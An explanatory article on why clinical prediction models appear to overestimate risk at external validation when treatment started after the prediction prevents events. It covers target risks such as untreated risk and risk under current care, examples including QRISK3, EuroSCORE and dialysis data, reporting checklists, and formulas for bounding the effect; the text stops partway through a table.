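# Why clinical prediction models overestimate risk in new settings when later treatment changes the outcome

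## What external validation compares, and where later treatment enters

A clinical prediction model is an equation or algorithm that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, to estimate the chance of a particular event within a set period. General practitioners use such models to estimate the ten-year chance of a heart attack or stroke, and hospitals use them to flag patients who may go into septic shock within hours. Most of these models are meant to guide treatment decisions, in which clinicians offer a drug or closer monitoring only to patients above some level of risk.

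Before relying on a model in a new place, researchers test it on patients from outside the data used to build it. These tests often find fewer events than the model predicted. Researchers usually conclude that the model overestimates risk, but treatment given after the prediction may have prevented some events. The standard fix for overestimation is recalibration, which adjusts a model's predicted risks to match the event rate in the new data. Recalibration helps if the model was wrong, but if the model correctly predicted the risk without treatment, recalibration makes that prediction too low for patients whom clinicians have not yet treated.

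### One patient, from measurement to label

A hypothetical 58-year-old man has a routine check. His doctor enters his age, smoking history, blood pressure and cholesterol into a model, which estimates a 20% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The moment of that calculation is the prediction time, and the ten years are the horizon. The doctor considers this risk high, they discuss it, and a month later the man starts a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The statin is a later treatment because he started it after the prediction time and before anyone recorded the outcome. He has no heart attack or stroke in the ten years, so his record shows "no event". This is his label, the recorded outcome that researchers use to train or test a model.

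A research team now uses his record to test the model. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) write in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that the dataset must contain at least the outcome and the values of the model's predictors. The team enters his predictors, gets a predicted risk of 20%, and compares it with the recorded outcome, "no event". The conversation and the statin came after the predictors were recorded and before the outcome, but the calculation includes neither.

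Readers often could not tell from a published study whether participants had started statins during follow-up. In *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, Pajouheshnia, Damen and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 articles on cardiovascular models published up to June 2013, and only three reported changes in medication during follow-up. Reporting rules have since improved a little. The checklist in the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) has an item for reporting treatments and how they were handled, though only "if relevant".

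Notation from causal inference makes the mismatch exact. Following Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, let A be 1 if the patient starts the treatment after the prediction time and 0 if he does not. Y⁰ is the outcome he would have without the treatment, and Y¹ is the outcome he would have with it. These are his untreated and treated potential outcomes. The recorded outcome Y equals Y¹ if he took the treatment and Y⁰ if he did not, an assumption called consistency. (It can fail where one word in the record covers several different treatments, which Boyer and colleagues think likely in routinely collected data.)

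A patient's untreated risk is the chance of the event if he never starts the treatment in question and other routine care continues. It is written P(Y⁰ = 1 | X), where Y⁰ is his outcome without the treatment and X is his predictors. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) lists it as one of four risks that a model might target. A model of untreated risk predicts Y⁰, but for the man on the statin, the research team compares that prediction with Y¹, his outcome with the treatment. Once a patient has taken a treatment, his outcome without it is unknowable, a difficulty that Keogh and van Geloven (2023) call fundamental in *Prediction under interventions*. Recent work tries to estimate the missing outcome. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), for example, measures a cardiovascular model's performance against estimated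 survival times under a strategy of doing nothing.

### The measures

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a place or period that its developers did not use to build it. The testers apply the model without refitting it and assess how well it predicts these patients' outcomes.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. We can observe whether a patient had the event but not what their risk was, so calibration is always assessed in groups. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about 10 in 100 should have the event. The simplest summary is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), the number of events that happened divided by the sum of the predicted risks. A ratio below 1 means that the model appears to overestimate. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and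 colleagues describe a model of in-hospital death from COVID-19 with a pooled O:E of 0.65 across 24 cohorts, or 65 deaths for every 100 predicted. The plausible range for a new cohort was 0.23 to 1.89, so the model could predict about four times too many deaths in one hospital and only a little over half of the deaths in another.

O:E averages over everyone, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. A calibration plot shows them separately. It plots the observed proportion of events against predicted risk, so perfect predictions lie on the diagonal and overestimates fall below it. The plot is usually accompanied by the calibration intercept and slope, which Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) define in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. Both come from logistic regressions of the outcome on the log-odds of the predicted risk. The intercept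 is the constant estimated when the coefficient of the log-odds is fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0, and a negative value means overestimation on average. The slope is the coefficient itself, estimated along with the constant. Its ideal value is 1, and a lower value means that the predictions are too spread out, meaning too high for patients at high risk and too low for patients at low risk.

Riley and colleagues show why one number is not enough to judge calibration. They tested a model of 30-day death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients and found an O:E of 1.01, which is almost perfect. But the calibration slope was 0.72, and the plot showed that the model clearly overestimated risk for patients with predicted risks above 20%.

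Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. It is usually measured by the AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called the c-statistic), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, dividing every predicted risk by 100 would leave it unchanged even though the risks would no longer make sense, as Van Calster and colleagues point out in their 2024 guidance.

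### A thousand patients with correct predictions

Suppose 1,000 patients each have an untreated risk of 20%, and a model predicts 20% for each of them, or 200 events in total. After the prediction, half the patients, chosen at random, start a treatment that halves the odds of the event.

Odds are the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event, so a 20% risk is odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. Halving the odds gives 0.125, which is a risk of 0.125/1.125, or 11.1%. The treatment therefore lowers the risk by 44% (the relative risk reduction), not 50%. The 500 untreated patients have 100 events, and the 500 treated patients have about 56. The total is about 156 against 200 predicted, so O:E is 0.78 and the calibration intercept is about −0.31. An analyst with only these figures would report that the model overestimates risk, although every prediction of untreated risk was right.

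The missing 44 events are the ones that the treatment prevented. Some researchers instead assume the model is right and interpret the gap as the treatment's effect. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) sets out the conditions for doing this. One of its checks is whether the model still predicts well for patients in the new period who received the old treatment. An O:E of 0.78 measures the model's error if later treatment did nothing and the treatment's benefit if the model was right, but the ratio alone cannot distinguish these cases.

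Real patients differ in risk, and clinicians do not choose whom to treat at random. In the next example, the average untreated risk is still 20%, but 500 patients have a risk of 10% and 500 a risk of 30%. The predictions are again correct for every patient. The table compares three invented cohorts, with the same treatment in each.

| | Nobody starts treatment | A random half starts | The higher-risk half starts |
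|---|---|---|---|
| Events (200 predicted) | 200 | 157 | 138 |
| O:E | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | −0.31 | −0.47 |
| Calibration slope | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Treating patients at random shifts the whole calibration curve down but barely changes the slope or AUC. Treating the higher-risk half makes the model appear to perform worse than random treatment does. The treated patients' risk falls from 30% to about 18%, much closer to the 10% of the others, so outcomes differ less between the two groups than the model predicts. A slope well below 1 is also a classic sign of overfitting, in which a model has learned random noise in its development data. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, list both overfitting and differences in treatment policy (the pattern of who gets treated, when, and with what) among the causes of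 poor calibration. The calibration plot alone cannot show which of the two caused the low slope.

A simulation under less idealized conditions gave similar results. In *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model*, Pajouheshnia, Peelen and colleagues (2017) generated cohorts of 1,000 patients with an average untreated risk of 20%, gave half of them a treatment that halved the odds of the outcome, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. When they assigned treatment at random, the average O:E was 0.79 and the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.66. When higher-risk patients were more likely to be treated, O:E was 0.76 and the AUC 0.63. Even with nobody treated, O:E varied between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.09, so a ratio of 0.9 in one cohort of 1,000 is weak evidence that a model overestimates risk.

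### Treatment compared with the training data

All these examples assume a model trained on untreated patients, but many models were trained on data that included treated patients. Later treatment causes overestimation only if it is more common or more effective in the validation data than in the training data.

In the example of 1,000 patients with a uniform 20% risk, the developers might have built their model on a cohort where a random half had started the treatment, and ignored that fact. Their model would then predict 15.6% for everyone, which is the risk under current care, meaning the chance of the event when clinicians treat some patients as they now do. If a new hospital also treats a random half, 156 events occur, matching the prediction. If it treats everyone, 111 occur and O:E is 0.71. If it treats half but with a stronger drug that cuts the odds to a quarter, O:E is 0.83. If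 it treats nobody, 200 events occur, O:E is 1.29, and the model underestimates risk.

A model can mispredict events in a new hospital even when the overall share of treated patients matches the development data. In the cohort with risks of 10% and 30%, a model developed where clinicians treated the higher-risk half predicts 138 events. A hospital that treats the same number of patients, but chooses them at random, has 157, for an O:E of 1.14. Van Geloven and colleagues require that, within every subgroup the predictors define, a similar proportion of patients start treatment as in the development data. Their example is QRISK3, a British model of ten-year cardiovascular risk. Its developers used people who were not taking statins at the start and ignored statins begun later. Its predicted risks therefore already include some benefit from statins, and a doctor who reads them as untreated risks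 will undertreat.

Underestimating risk gets less attention than overestimating it but is arguably more dangerous, because it makes patients who need treatment look safe. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Invited Commentary*, repeat an example from Dickerman and Hernán. Suppose developers train a model on data from a setting where patients with severe heart failure usually get a transplant. The model will perform poorly where transplants are scarce, because the low death rate it learned for those patients depended on the operation.

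### Ordinary care and prediction-prompted treatment

The doctor in the opening case prescribed the statin because of the model's 20% prediction. Suppose instead that a colleague at a practice without the model had prescribed it because of the cholesterol reading alone. The statin would then be ordinary care, meaning treatment that clinicians would have given without seeing the prediction. The patient's record would still contain the same predictors, drug and label.

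Improvements in ordinary care probably contributed to the growing overestimation of risk by EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe its performance across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Early in the period, 4.1% of patients died against a predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died against a predicted 7.6%, so O:E fell from 0.73 to 0.37, while the AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Anaesthesia, surgery and postoperative care had improved, and patients could benefit from this without having a risk score. The mix of patients and operations also changed, and these figures do not show how much of the drop was due to better care.

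*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a prediction prompts treatment. A model forecasts dangerously low blood pressure within six hours in ward patients with sepsis. When clinicians see a high prediction, they immediately give intravenous fluids and hydrocortisone, a steroid. The patient's blood pressure holds, so the predicted event never appears in the record. As a result, the model seems to perform worse when the treatment is more effective.

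Only a model in use can prompt treatment. When researchers apply a new model to old records, no clinician in those records saw its predictions, so any later treatment there is ordinary care, even if some other risk score prompted it. Once a hospital switches the model on, its predictions become a cause of the outcomes that it forecasts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, treat that switch as an intervention in its own right, one that replaces the historical treatment policy with a policy that depends on the model. The new treatment also falls where the predictions are high, as in the right-hand column of the table. (Some models lead clinicians to withhold treatment from patients with a poor outlook, which pushes outcomes towards the prediction.)

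Pajouheshnia and colleagues' review introduced the terms "guided" treatment, which a model exists to help clinicians decide on, and "background" treatment, which is everything else that patients receive. This distinction is separate from the one between ordinary and prompted treatment. Statins, for example, are a guided treatment for a cardiovascular model in every cohort, including cohorts whose doctors had never heard of the model. Knowing whether a treatment is guided helps determine which risk the model ought to predict, while knowing whether the prediction prompted it helps determine whether the model's own use has changed the data.

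After deployment, both kinds of treatment occur in the same wards, and clinicians seldom record what prompted a prescription. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If clinicians follow them closely while the model appears to become less accurate, the apparent decline may be a sign of success.

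## Deciding which risk the model is meant to predict

The model predicted 200 events, and about 156 happened. It was right about the untreated risk but overestimated the risk under current care, so we can't check whether the model is wrong until we specify which risk it was meant to predict.

Drug trials have the same problem, because patients often start another treatment partway through and the result depends on how statisticians handle their later outcomes. An addendum to ICH E9, the international guideline on statistics in drug trials, lists five strategies. Statisticians can ignore the change of treatment, count it as part of the outcome, count outcomes only until it happens, estimate what would have happened without it, or study only the patients who would not have changed treatment in either arm of the trial. In 2020, van Geloven and colleagues applied the first four to prediction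 models. They left out the last because it concerns a hypothetical subgroup with no obvious counterpart in prediction. Each of the four defines a different risk for the same patient, just as each strategy defines a different treatment effect in a trial.

### Four target risks

The patients considered here are all event-free and untreated at the prediction time. X denotes their predictors, h the horizon, T the time until the event, and V the time until they start one particular treatment, such as a statin or a transplant.

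The simplest option is to ignore the treatment and count every event up to the horizon:

P(T ≤ h | X)

V does not appear, so this is the risk under current care. It is useful to a patient or planner who wants to know what to expect if care does not change. Researchers must keep following patients after treatment starts, and the predictions hold in a new place only if clinicians there treat similar patients about as often. Models that forecast from electronic health records usually have this target, whether or not their developers state it. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) describes their common target as predictive rather than interventional and says their forecasts reflect the care in the records.

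Researchers can instead count starting treatment as an event in its own right:

P(min(T, V) ≤ h | X)

A model can predict the combined risk of the event or the treatment, whichever comes first. This makes sense when the treatment probably prevented an imminent event, as when surgeons reopen a blocked coronary artery just before a heart attack. It also helps when needing treatment is the clearest sign of a bad outcome. One model of severe complications in pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) counts intubation, transfusion and dialysis among its outcomes. Follow-up can stop when treatment starts, but the new hospital's treatment policy must still match the policy where the model was developed. If the new hospital treats more readily, the model will underestimate the combined risk.

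For a scarce treatment, the useful number may be the risk of having the event before treatment arrives:

P(T ≤ h, T < V | X)

The standard example is the risk of dying on the waiting list for a liver transplant, which excludes deaths after the transplant. This target also depends on the treatment policy, but in the opposite direction. If the new hospital treats more patients, or treats them sooner, the model will overestimate the risk.

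The last target is the risk if the patient never starts the treatment:

P(T⁰ ≤ h | X)

T⁰ is the time at which the event would happen without treatment, so this is the untreated risk, P(Y⁰ = 1 | X) in the earlier notation. For example, a couple deciding whether to try IVF would want to know their chance of conceiving naturally. Predicting untreated risk doesn't require the old and new settings to have the same treatment policy, but it does require assumptions about the patients who started treatment.

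### One group of patients, four risks

In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 have the event before treatment can start. Of the remaining 900 patients, 300 start treatment, and 30 of them (10%) have the event. The other 600 do not start treatment, and 120 of them (20%) have the event.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have the event before any treatment starts, 300 are then treated, and 600 are never treated. The event later occurs in 30 of the treated patients and 120 of the untreated ones. Counting all events regardless of treatment gives 100 + 30 + 120 = 250, a risk of 25%. Counting treatment itself as an event gives 100 + 300 + 120 = 520, or 52%. Counting only events in patients who have not been treated gives 100 + 120 = 220, or 22%. If the 300 treated patients would have had the same 20% risk without treatment as the 600 untreated patients, 180 of those 900 would have had the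 event. Adding the first 100 gives 280, so the risk without treatment would be 28%.

The middle column of the table shows these results. The other columns show the same patients, with the same 10% and 20% risks, in hospitals that treat nobody or twice as many.

| Target risk | Nobody starts treatment | 300 of the 900 start | 600 of the 900 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event, ignoring treatment | 28% | 25% | 22% |
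| Event or treatment | 28% | 52% | 76% |
| Event before treatment | 28% | 22% | 16% |
| Event if never treated | 28% | 28% | 28% |

Only the bottom row stays the same when the treatment policy changes. Suppose two models are built in the middle hospital and are both correct there. In the hospital on the right, the model that predicts events before treatment would have an O:E of 0.73, and the model of risk under current care would have an O:E of 0.88. A correct model of untreated risk would need no change.

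The untreated risk stays stable only against changes in the treatment that the developers named. It still changes if other care improves, as happened during the years when EuroSCORE's predictions drifted, or if the new patients differ in ways that the predictors miss.

### Patients starting dialysis

The four risks can be much further apart than in this example. Van Geloven and colleagues estimated all of them for 2,045 Dutch patients with kidney failure who started dialysis between 1997 and 2007. The event was death and the treatment was a kidney transplant. During follow-up, 749 patients received a transplant and 1,470 died, 248 of them after a transplant. The researchers needed those 248 deaths to calculate the risk under current care, but the dialysis study had stopped following patients at transplant, so they linked its records to a national registry to find them.

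For a 50-year-old starting haemodialysis, the estimated ten-year risks were:

| Target risk | Ten-year estimate |
|---|---|
| Death, ignoring transplants | 43% |
| Death or transplant | 95% |
| Death before transplant | 34% |
| Death if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% |

A model that correctly gave such patients an untreated risk of 60% would have an O:E of about 0.72 against observed deaths. The gap was smaller for 70-year-olds, fewer of whom received transplants. The combined risk of death or transplant was very similar at 50 and 70, because younger patients were less likely to die but more likely to get a kidney. Judged only by this combined risk, the two ages would look equally badly off.

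These models had only two predictors, age and type of dialysis, and the researchers did not intend them for clinical use, but they show how much the choice of target matters. In a review of 16 models of death on dialysis that the paper cites, five stopped following patients at transplant, a method meant to estimate the risk without a transplant, but did not explain how that changed the meaning of the result. Three counted deaths after transplant, three excluded transplant recipients, and five did not mention how they handled transplants. A clinician could not compare the predictions of the 16 models, and could not interpret those of the last five.

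### What the untreated risk costs

In the group of 1,000, anyone with complete records could calculate the first three risks. The fourth required assuming that the 300 treated patients would have had a 20% risk without treatment. If clinicians had chosen to treat sicker patients, whose untreated risk was 35%, the group's untreated risk would be 32.5% instead of 28%.

From the records alone, we can tell only that the untreated risk is between 22% and 52%. If nobody had been treated, the 220 patients who had the event before or without treatment would still have had it, and the 480 who went untreated and event-free would still have been event-free. We can't tell what would have happened to the other 300, who were treated before any event. The untreated risk is 22% if none of them would have had the event and 52% if all of them would. These limits are the risks of "event before treatment" and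 "event or treatment". By the same reasoning, the untreated risk in the Dutch data could be anywhere from about 34% to 95% without further assumptions. The assumptions narrow this range to 59–62%.

Estimating patients' untreated risk requires three assumptions. Exchangeability means that no unmeasured confounding remains after researchers adjust for everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. This is usually the hardest to satisfy. Doctors respond to how a patient is doing, so measurements from the time of prediction are rarely enough, and researchers cannot tell from the data whether something is missing. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest asking the people who made the treatment decisions. Consistency, which is already built into the notation for potential outcomes, could fail, for example, if people took better care of themselves because they knew that no treatment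 was available. Positivity requires that some patients of every kind remain untreated. If every patient with a certain characteristic starts treatment within a year, the data contain no information about their untreated risk after that, and the developers may have to shorten the prediction horizon.

The Dutch estimate of 59–62% came from four methods. Two assumed that only age and dialysis type affected who received a transplant. The other two used weighting to account for other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium as they changed over time. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all four would be wrong if doctors chose transplant patients based on something that nobody recorded. Surgeons tend to operate on fitter patients, so if the recorded data miss part of that fitness, the true untreated risk is probably lower than 59%.

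Dropping everyone who later started treatment does not avoid the problem. In the group of 1,000, this leaves 700 patients with 220 events, a risk of 31% instead of the correct 28%. The estimate is too high because patients had to stay event-free long enough to start treatment, so dropping them removes 300 people who got through the early period without an event and keeps all 100 who had one.

The other shortcut is to include treatment at the prediction time as a predictor and then set it to "no". Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, try this with PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk from New Zealand. For a woman who smokes and takes blood-pressure drugs, the model gives a risk of 11%, which falls to 8% if she is entered as not taking them. The lower figure is not a reason for her to stop the drugs. Doctors had probably prescribed them to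 people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises risk but was not included in the model. The 8% is the risk of people who were not on the drugs, and those people were different from her to begin with.

### QRISK3: one target, another reading

QRISK3 predicts risk under current care, but doctors use it as if it predicted risk without treatment. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle developed it in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* (2017), using records from 1998 to 2015 for 7.9 million patients in England aged 25 to 84. During follow-up, 696,387 of these patients (8.8%) started a statin, and 7.5% of the total follow-up time came after they started.

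The paper presents the model as an aid to treatment decisions. It classes a ten-year risk of 10% or more as high, in line with national guidance, and notes that the extra predictors in QRISK3 could determine whether a patient takes preventive treatment. To make that decision, a patient needs to know her risk without treatment, which the model does not estimate.

Averaged over everyone, statin use during 7.5% of follow-up time is too little to matter much. But doctors prescribe statins mainly to people at higher risk, so the share is probably larger near the 10% decision threshold. Suppose a woman's untreated risk is 11%, a third of patients like her started a statin at the outset, and it cut their risk by 30%. The model would predict a risk of 9.9% for her and class her as low risk.

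The developers' own validation could not have revealed this. They tested the model on 328 other practices over the same years, where doctors prescribed statins in much the same way, so they were testing its predictions of risk under current care. Even there, the observed ten-year risk was somewhat higher than the average prediction (5.8% against 4.7% in women, and 7.5% against 6.4% in men). Because the model predicts risk under current care, statins can explain a low O:E in a later cohort only if patients there took more of them, or more effective ones, than patients did between 1998 and 2015.

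QR4, a newer model from QRISK3's developers (Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, 2024, *Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*), is also meant to inform decisions about preventive drugs, so the same question applies to it.

Misreading which risk a model predicts can do more harm than moving someone across a threshold. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a model of death from pneumonia, which its developers hoped would identify low-risk patients who could be treated at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk. These patients had done well in the past because hospitals treated them intensively, so sending them home would have removed the reason for their low risk. The opposite mismatch is also common. Of 58 studies that modelled outcomes of ECMO, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart and lungs, all used only patients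 who had received it, yet the main aim of 11 was to help decide who should start it. Those models predict risk with ECMO and cannot estimate risk without it.

### The case for risk under current care

Some statisticians would avoid the untreated risk altogether. Van Geloven and colleagues cite the advice of Andersen and Keiding (2011) to "stick to this world", which often makes sense because many people who ask about risk are not deciding about treatment. A 50-year-old starting dialysis who wants to know his risk of dying within ten years should be told 43%, because he may well get a transplant. The 60% figure describes a world without kidney transplants. A health service planning its dialysis places needs to know how many patients will still be alive and on dialysis, which also depends on how many transplants surgeons perform. Researchers can also estimate risk under current care without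 guessing at unseen outcomes, and can check it against ordinary records.

For most treatments, nobody is interested in the untreated risk. Pajouheshnia and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death within six months from kidney failure, to help decide who should receive a transplant. All the patients are on dialysis, and nobody wants to know their risk without it. The model should predict their risk without a transplant, with dialysis included as part of current care.

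The weak point in the argument is the word "current", because care differs between hospitals and changes over time. *The risks of risk assessment* points out that developers often define current care poorly, so a doctor cannot tell what "more aggressive than current care" would mean for a given patient. A model of risk under current care relies on the next hospital treating patients as the last one did, which nobody can check in advance. If doctors use the model to decide on the treatment in question, they also change the treatment policy that its predictions depend on.

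The 2020 paper argues that a model's intended use should determine which risk it predicts, and this seems right. If clinicians will use the model to decide on a treatment, it should predict the risk without that treatment and with everything else as usual. If the model won't guide treatment decisions, risk under current care is the better choice, because it answers the question directly and needs fewer assumptions. A model with both uses can report both risks, as the Dutch example does. "Without treatment" may also need a precise definition. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* separates the risk under an "untreated" strategy from the risk under "do nothing", and estimates the missing survival times differently for each.

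### What studies have to report

A reader can work out a model's target only if its developers reported how they handled treatment. The 2015 TRIPOD checklist, the standard list of what a prediction-model paper should contain, covered this only in item 5c, on details of the treatments patients received, if relevant. Collins and colleagues replaced it in 2024 with TRIPOD+AI, which has three relevant items. Item 6c covers treatments and how they were handled, item 20b adds treatments to the patient characteristics that a paper should report for each data source, and item 3b covers the model's intended purpose. An author who follows all three carefully will usually reveal the target, but no item requires the author to name it or to separate treatment at the prediction time from later treatment. Item 16 covers differences between the development and validation data in setting, eligibility, outcome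 and predictors, but not in treatment, although a difference in treatment alone can produce a low O:E.

PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the quality of prediction-model studies, has even less on the subject. None of its 34 questions for assessors mentions treatment. If the developers stopped following patients when treatment started, an assessor could raise the problem under the question about censored data. An assessor could also raise it when rating whether the outcome matches the model's intended use. Someone who did not already know about the problem would probably miss it. In 2024 van Geloven and colleagues had proposed adding a description of the target risk to both TRIPOD and PROBAST, including whether it concerns existing, new or future users of the treatment.

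Pajouheshnia and colleagues reviewed 302 cardiovascular articles published before these checklists and found that 91 (30%) gave no information about treatment. The share that did rose from 56% of articles published up to 2008 to 83% of those published from 2009 to mid-2013, but nearly all of this information concerned treatment at the start of the study. Of the 124 articles that developed a model, 54 included treatment as a predictor, and none modelled changes in treatment during follow-up. Of the 146 that validated a model, 38 restricted the analysis to untreated patients, none reported changes in medication during follow-up, and only five discussed whether differences in treatment might explain poor performance. Practice may be better now, but the reviewers noted that two other major cardiovascular models published after mid-2013 adjusted for later treatment no more than QRISK3 did.

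They recommend reporting the number of patients on each relevant treatment at the start, the treatments used during follow-up and, where it matters, for how long. The most useful figure for explaining a low O:E is the number of patients who started the treatment after the prediction time, in both the development and the validation data. In one Asian cohort that the review cites, which researchers used to validate an American cardiovascular model, 9.7% of patients took statins at the start and 63.7% did ten years later, so reporting only the first figure would have made the cohort seem largely untreated.

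## How much overestimation later treatment can cause

To judge whether later treatment could explain a low O:E, a reader needs to know which patients started the treatment and how well it works. The reader can then calculate the O:E that treatment alone would produce if every prediction of untreated risk were correct. If the actual O:E is much lower, something else is lowering it too.

### Working out the gap

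Take a group of patients with the same untreated risk, p. A share e of them start a treatment with a relative risk reduction of r. The risk stays at p for the others and falls to p(1 − r) for those on treatment, so the observed risk for the whole group is:

(1 − e)·p + e·p(1 − r) = p(1 − e·r)

Dividing the observed risk by the predicted risk p gives an O:E of 1 − e·r. If 40% of the group start a treatment (e = 0.4) with an r of 0.3, O:E is 0.88.

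In a real cohort, risk varies, and the patients who start treatment tend to be those at higher risk. A treatment can prevent only events that would otherwise have happened, so treating high-risk patients prevents more of them. Suppose a model predicts 100 events, and the 40% of patients who start treatment account for 70 of them. With an r of 0.3, the treatment prevents 21 events, and O:E is 0.79 instead of 0.88. If r is the same for everyone, then:

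O:E = 1 − r × (expected events among treated patients ÷ all expected events)

The fraction in brackets is the sum of the predicted risks of the patients who started treatment, divided by the sum for the whole cohort.

Epidemiologists weight subgroups in a similar way when they calculate how much disease a treatment could prevent in a population. *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* (Gonçalves and Suzuki, 2026) shows that each subgroup counts in proportion to its share of cases, not its share of people. In the paper's invented trial, the highest-risk group makes up 50% of participants and 66% of cases, while the lowest-risk group makes up 20% of participants and 9% of cases.

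*Use of a Risk Assessment Model for Venous Thromboembolism* (Gunaratne, Schulte and colleagues, 2025) studied 131,441 admissions to ten American hospitals. A model estimated each patient's chance of a blood clot in a vein within 14 days and recommended preventive drugs, mainly heparin, if that chance was above 0.75%. Doctors ordered the drugs for 44% of the patients with a recorded prediction. These patients accounted for about 58% of the expected clots, calculated by multiplying the number of patients in each group by their average predicted risk. If the drugs halved the risk (an assumed figure) and the predictions were the patients' correct risks without the drugs, O:E would be 0.71. The second assumption is doubtful, because the developers built the model from ordinary hospital records, which presumably included many patients on the drugs.

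Doctors at the ten hospitals ordered the drugs for 21% to 77% of low-risk patients and 87% to 98% of high-risk patients, depending on the hospital. On the same assumptions, a hospital at the bottom of both ranges would have an O:E of about 0.79 and one at the top of both would have an O:E of about 0.58, even if their patients were identical.

The formula uses the model's own predictions to divide the expected events between treated and untreated patients, which is a problem when those predictions are in doubt. An analyst can instead work backwards from the recorded events. In the example with 100 predicted events, 49 occur in treated patients and 30 in untreated patients. Dividing 49 by 0.7 gives the 70 events that would have happened in the treated group without treatment, and adding the other 30 gives 100. Epidemiologists use a similar formula, due to Miettinen, to estimate how much disease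 a risk factor causes. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* explains that it holds however much the exposed and unexposed groups differ, provided the relative risk is constant. So the calculation still works here even if doctors treated sicker patients, as long as r is right.

### Models built on partly treated data

If the developers ignored later treatment in their own data, the model already predicts a lower risk. Let e_old be the share treated in the development data and e_new the share in the validation data, both counted in expected events. The model predicts p(1 − e_old·r), the new cohort has an observed risk of p(1 − e_new·r), and so:

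O:E = (1 − e_new·r) ÷ (1 − e_old·r)

If the share treated rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and r is 0.3, O:E is 0.82/0.94, or 0.87. A model built on untreated patients would have an O:E of 0.82 in the same cohort. If the new hospital also uses a stronger drug, the numerator needs a larger r than the denominator.

Few papers report e_old. If the analyst knows only that treatment was no more common in the development data than in the new cohort, O:E in this example could be anywhere from 0.82 to 1.

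### The lowest O:E that one treatment can explain

O:E is lowest when every patient starts the treatment, at 1 − r, so a treatment that cuts risk by 30% can't lower O:E below 0.70. For a model built on data in which some patients were treated, the minimum is higher, at (1 − r)/(1 − e_old·r), which is 0.74 with the figures above.

For a model of untreated risk, rearranging the formula gives the share of expected events that the treated patients must account for, (1 − O:E)/r. With an r of 0.3, an O:E of 0.85 requires 50% and an O:E of 0.75 requires 83%. An O:E of 0.65 would require 117%, which is impossible, so something else must explain part of the gap, possibly a second treatment, a fault in the model, a difference between the patients, or unrecorded events.

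EuroSCORE's ratio of observed to expected deaths (O:E), for example, fell from 0.73 to 0.37 over about a decade. A single improvement in care would have had to cut deaths by about 49% across all patients to explain that drop, so a combination of several smaller changes is more plausible.

The limit is only as reliable as the estimate of r. Lin, Nguyen‐Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of preterm pre‐eclampsia following low‐dose aspirin prophylaxis*, report two trials of aspirin in pregnant women at high risk of pre-eclampsia that leads to delivery before 37 weeks. Aspirin lowered the odds by 62% in a European trial and by 41% in an Asian one, so the limits would be about 0.38 and 0.59. An O:E of 0.50 in a cohort where everyone took aspirin could be due to aspirin alone according to the first trial but not the second. The confidence interval in the Asian trial ran from 8% to 63%,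 though, so even that trial doesn't rule it out. Before blaming another cause, an analyst should use the largest effect that the trials allow. (Trials often report odds or hazard ratios. Reading these as risk ratios makes a beneficial treatment look slightly stronger than it is, so the calculated limit is a little too low. This errs on the safe side.)

Chance can also take O:E below the limit. If 1,000 patients have 200 expected events and all the patients start a treatment with an r of 0.3, they will have 140 events on average. A single cohort could easily have 22 more or fewer, so its O:E could be from about 0.59 to 0.81.

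### The shape of the calibration curve

The formula p(1 − e·r) applies at each level of predicted risk, so the calibration curve depends on how e changes with p. In the table below, the model predicts untreated risk perfectly and the treatment halves the risk. In the second column, a random half of patients start treatment. In the third, the share who start it is twice the predicted risk, so 20% of patients at 10% risk start it and 80% of patients at 40% risk. In the last, everyone with a predicted risk above 20% starts it and nobody else does.

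| Predicted risk | Observed, random half treated | Observed, treatment rises with risk | Observed, everyone above 20% treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 19% | 14.3% | 15.4% | 19.0% |
| 21% | 15.8% | 16.6% | 10.5% |
| 30% | 22.5% | 21.0% | 15.0% |
| 40% | 30.0% | 24.0% | 20.0% |

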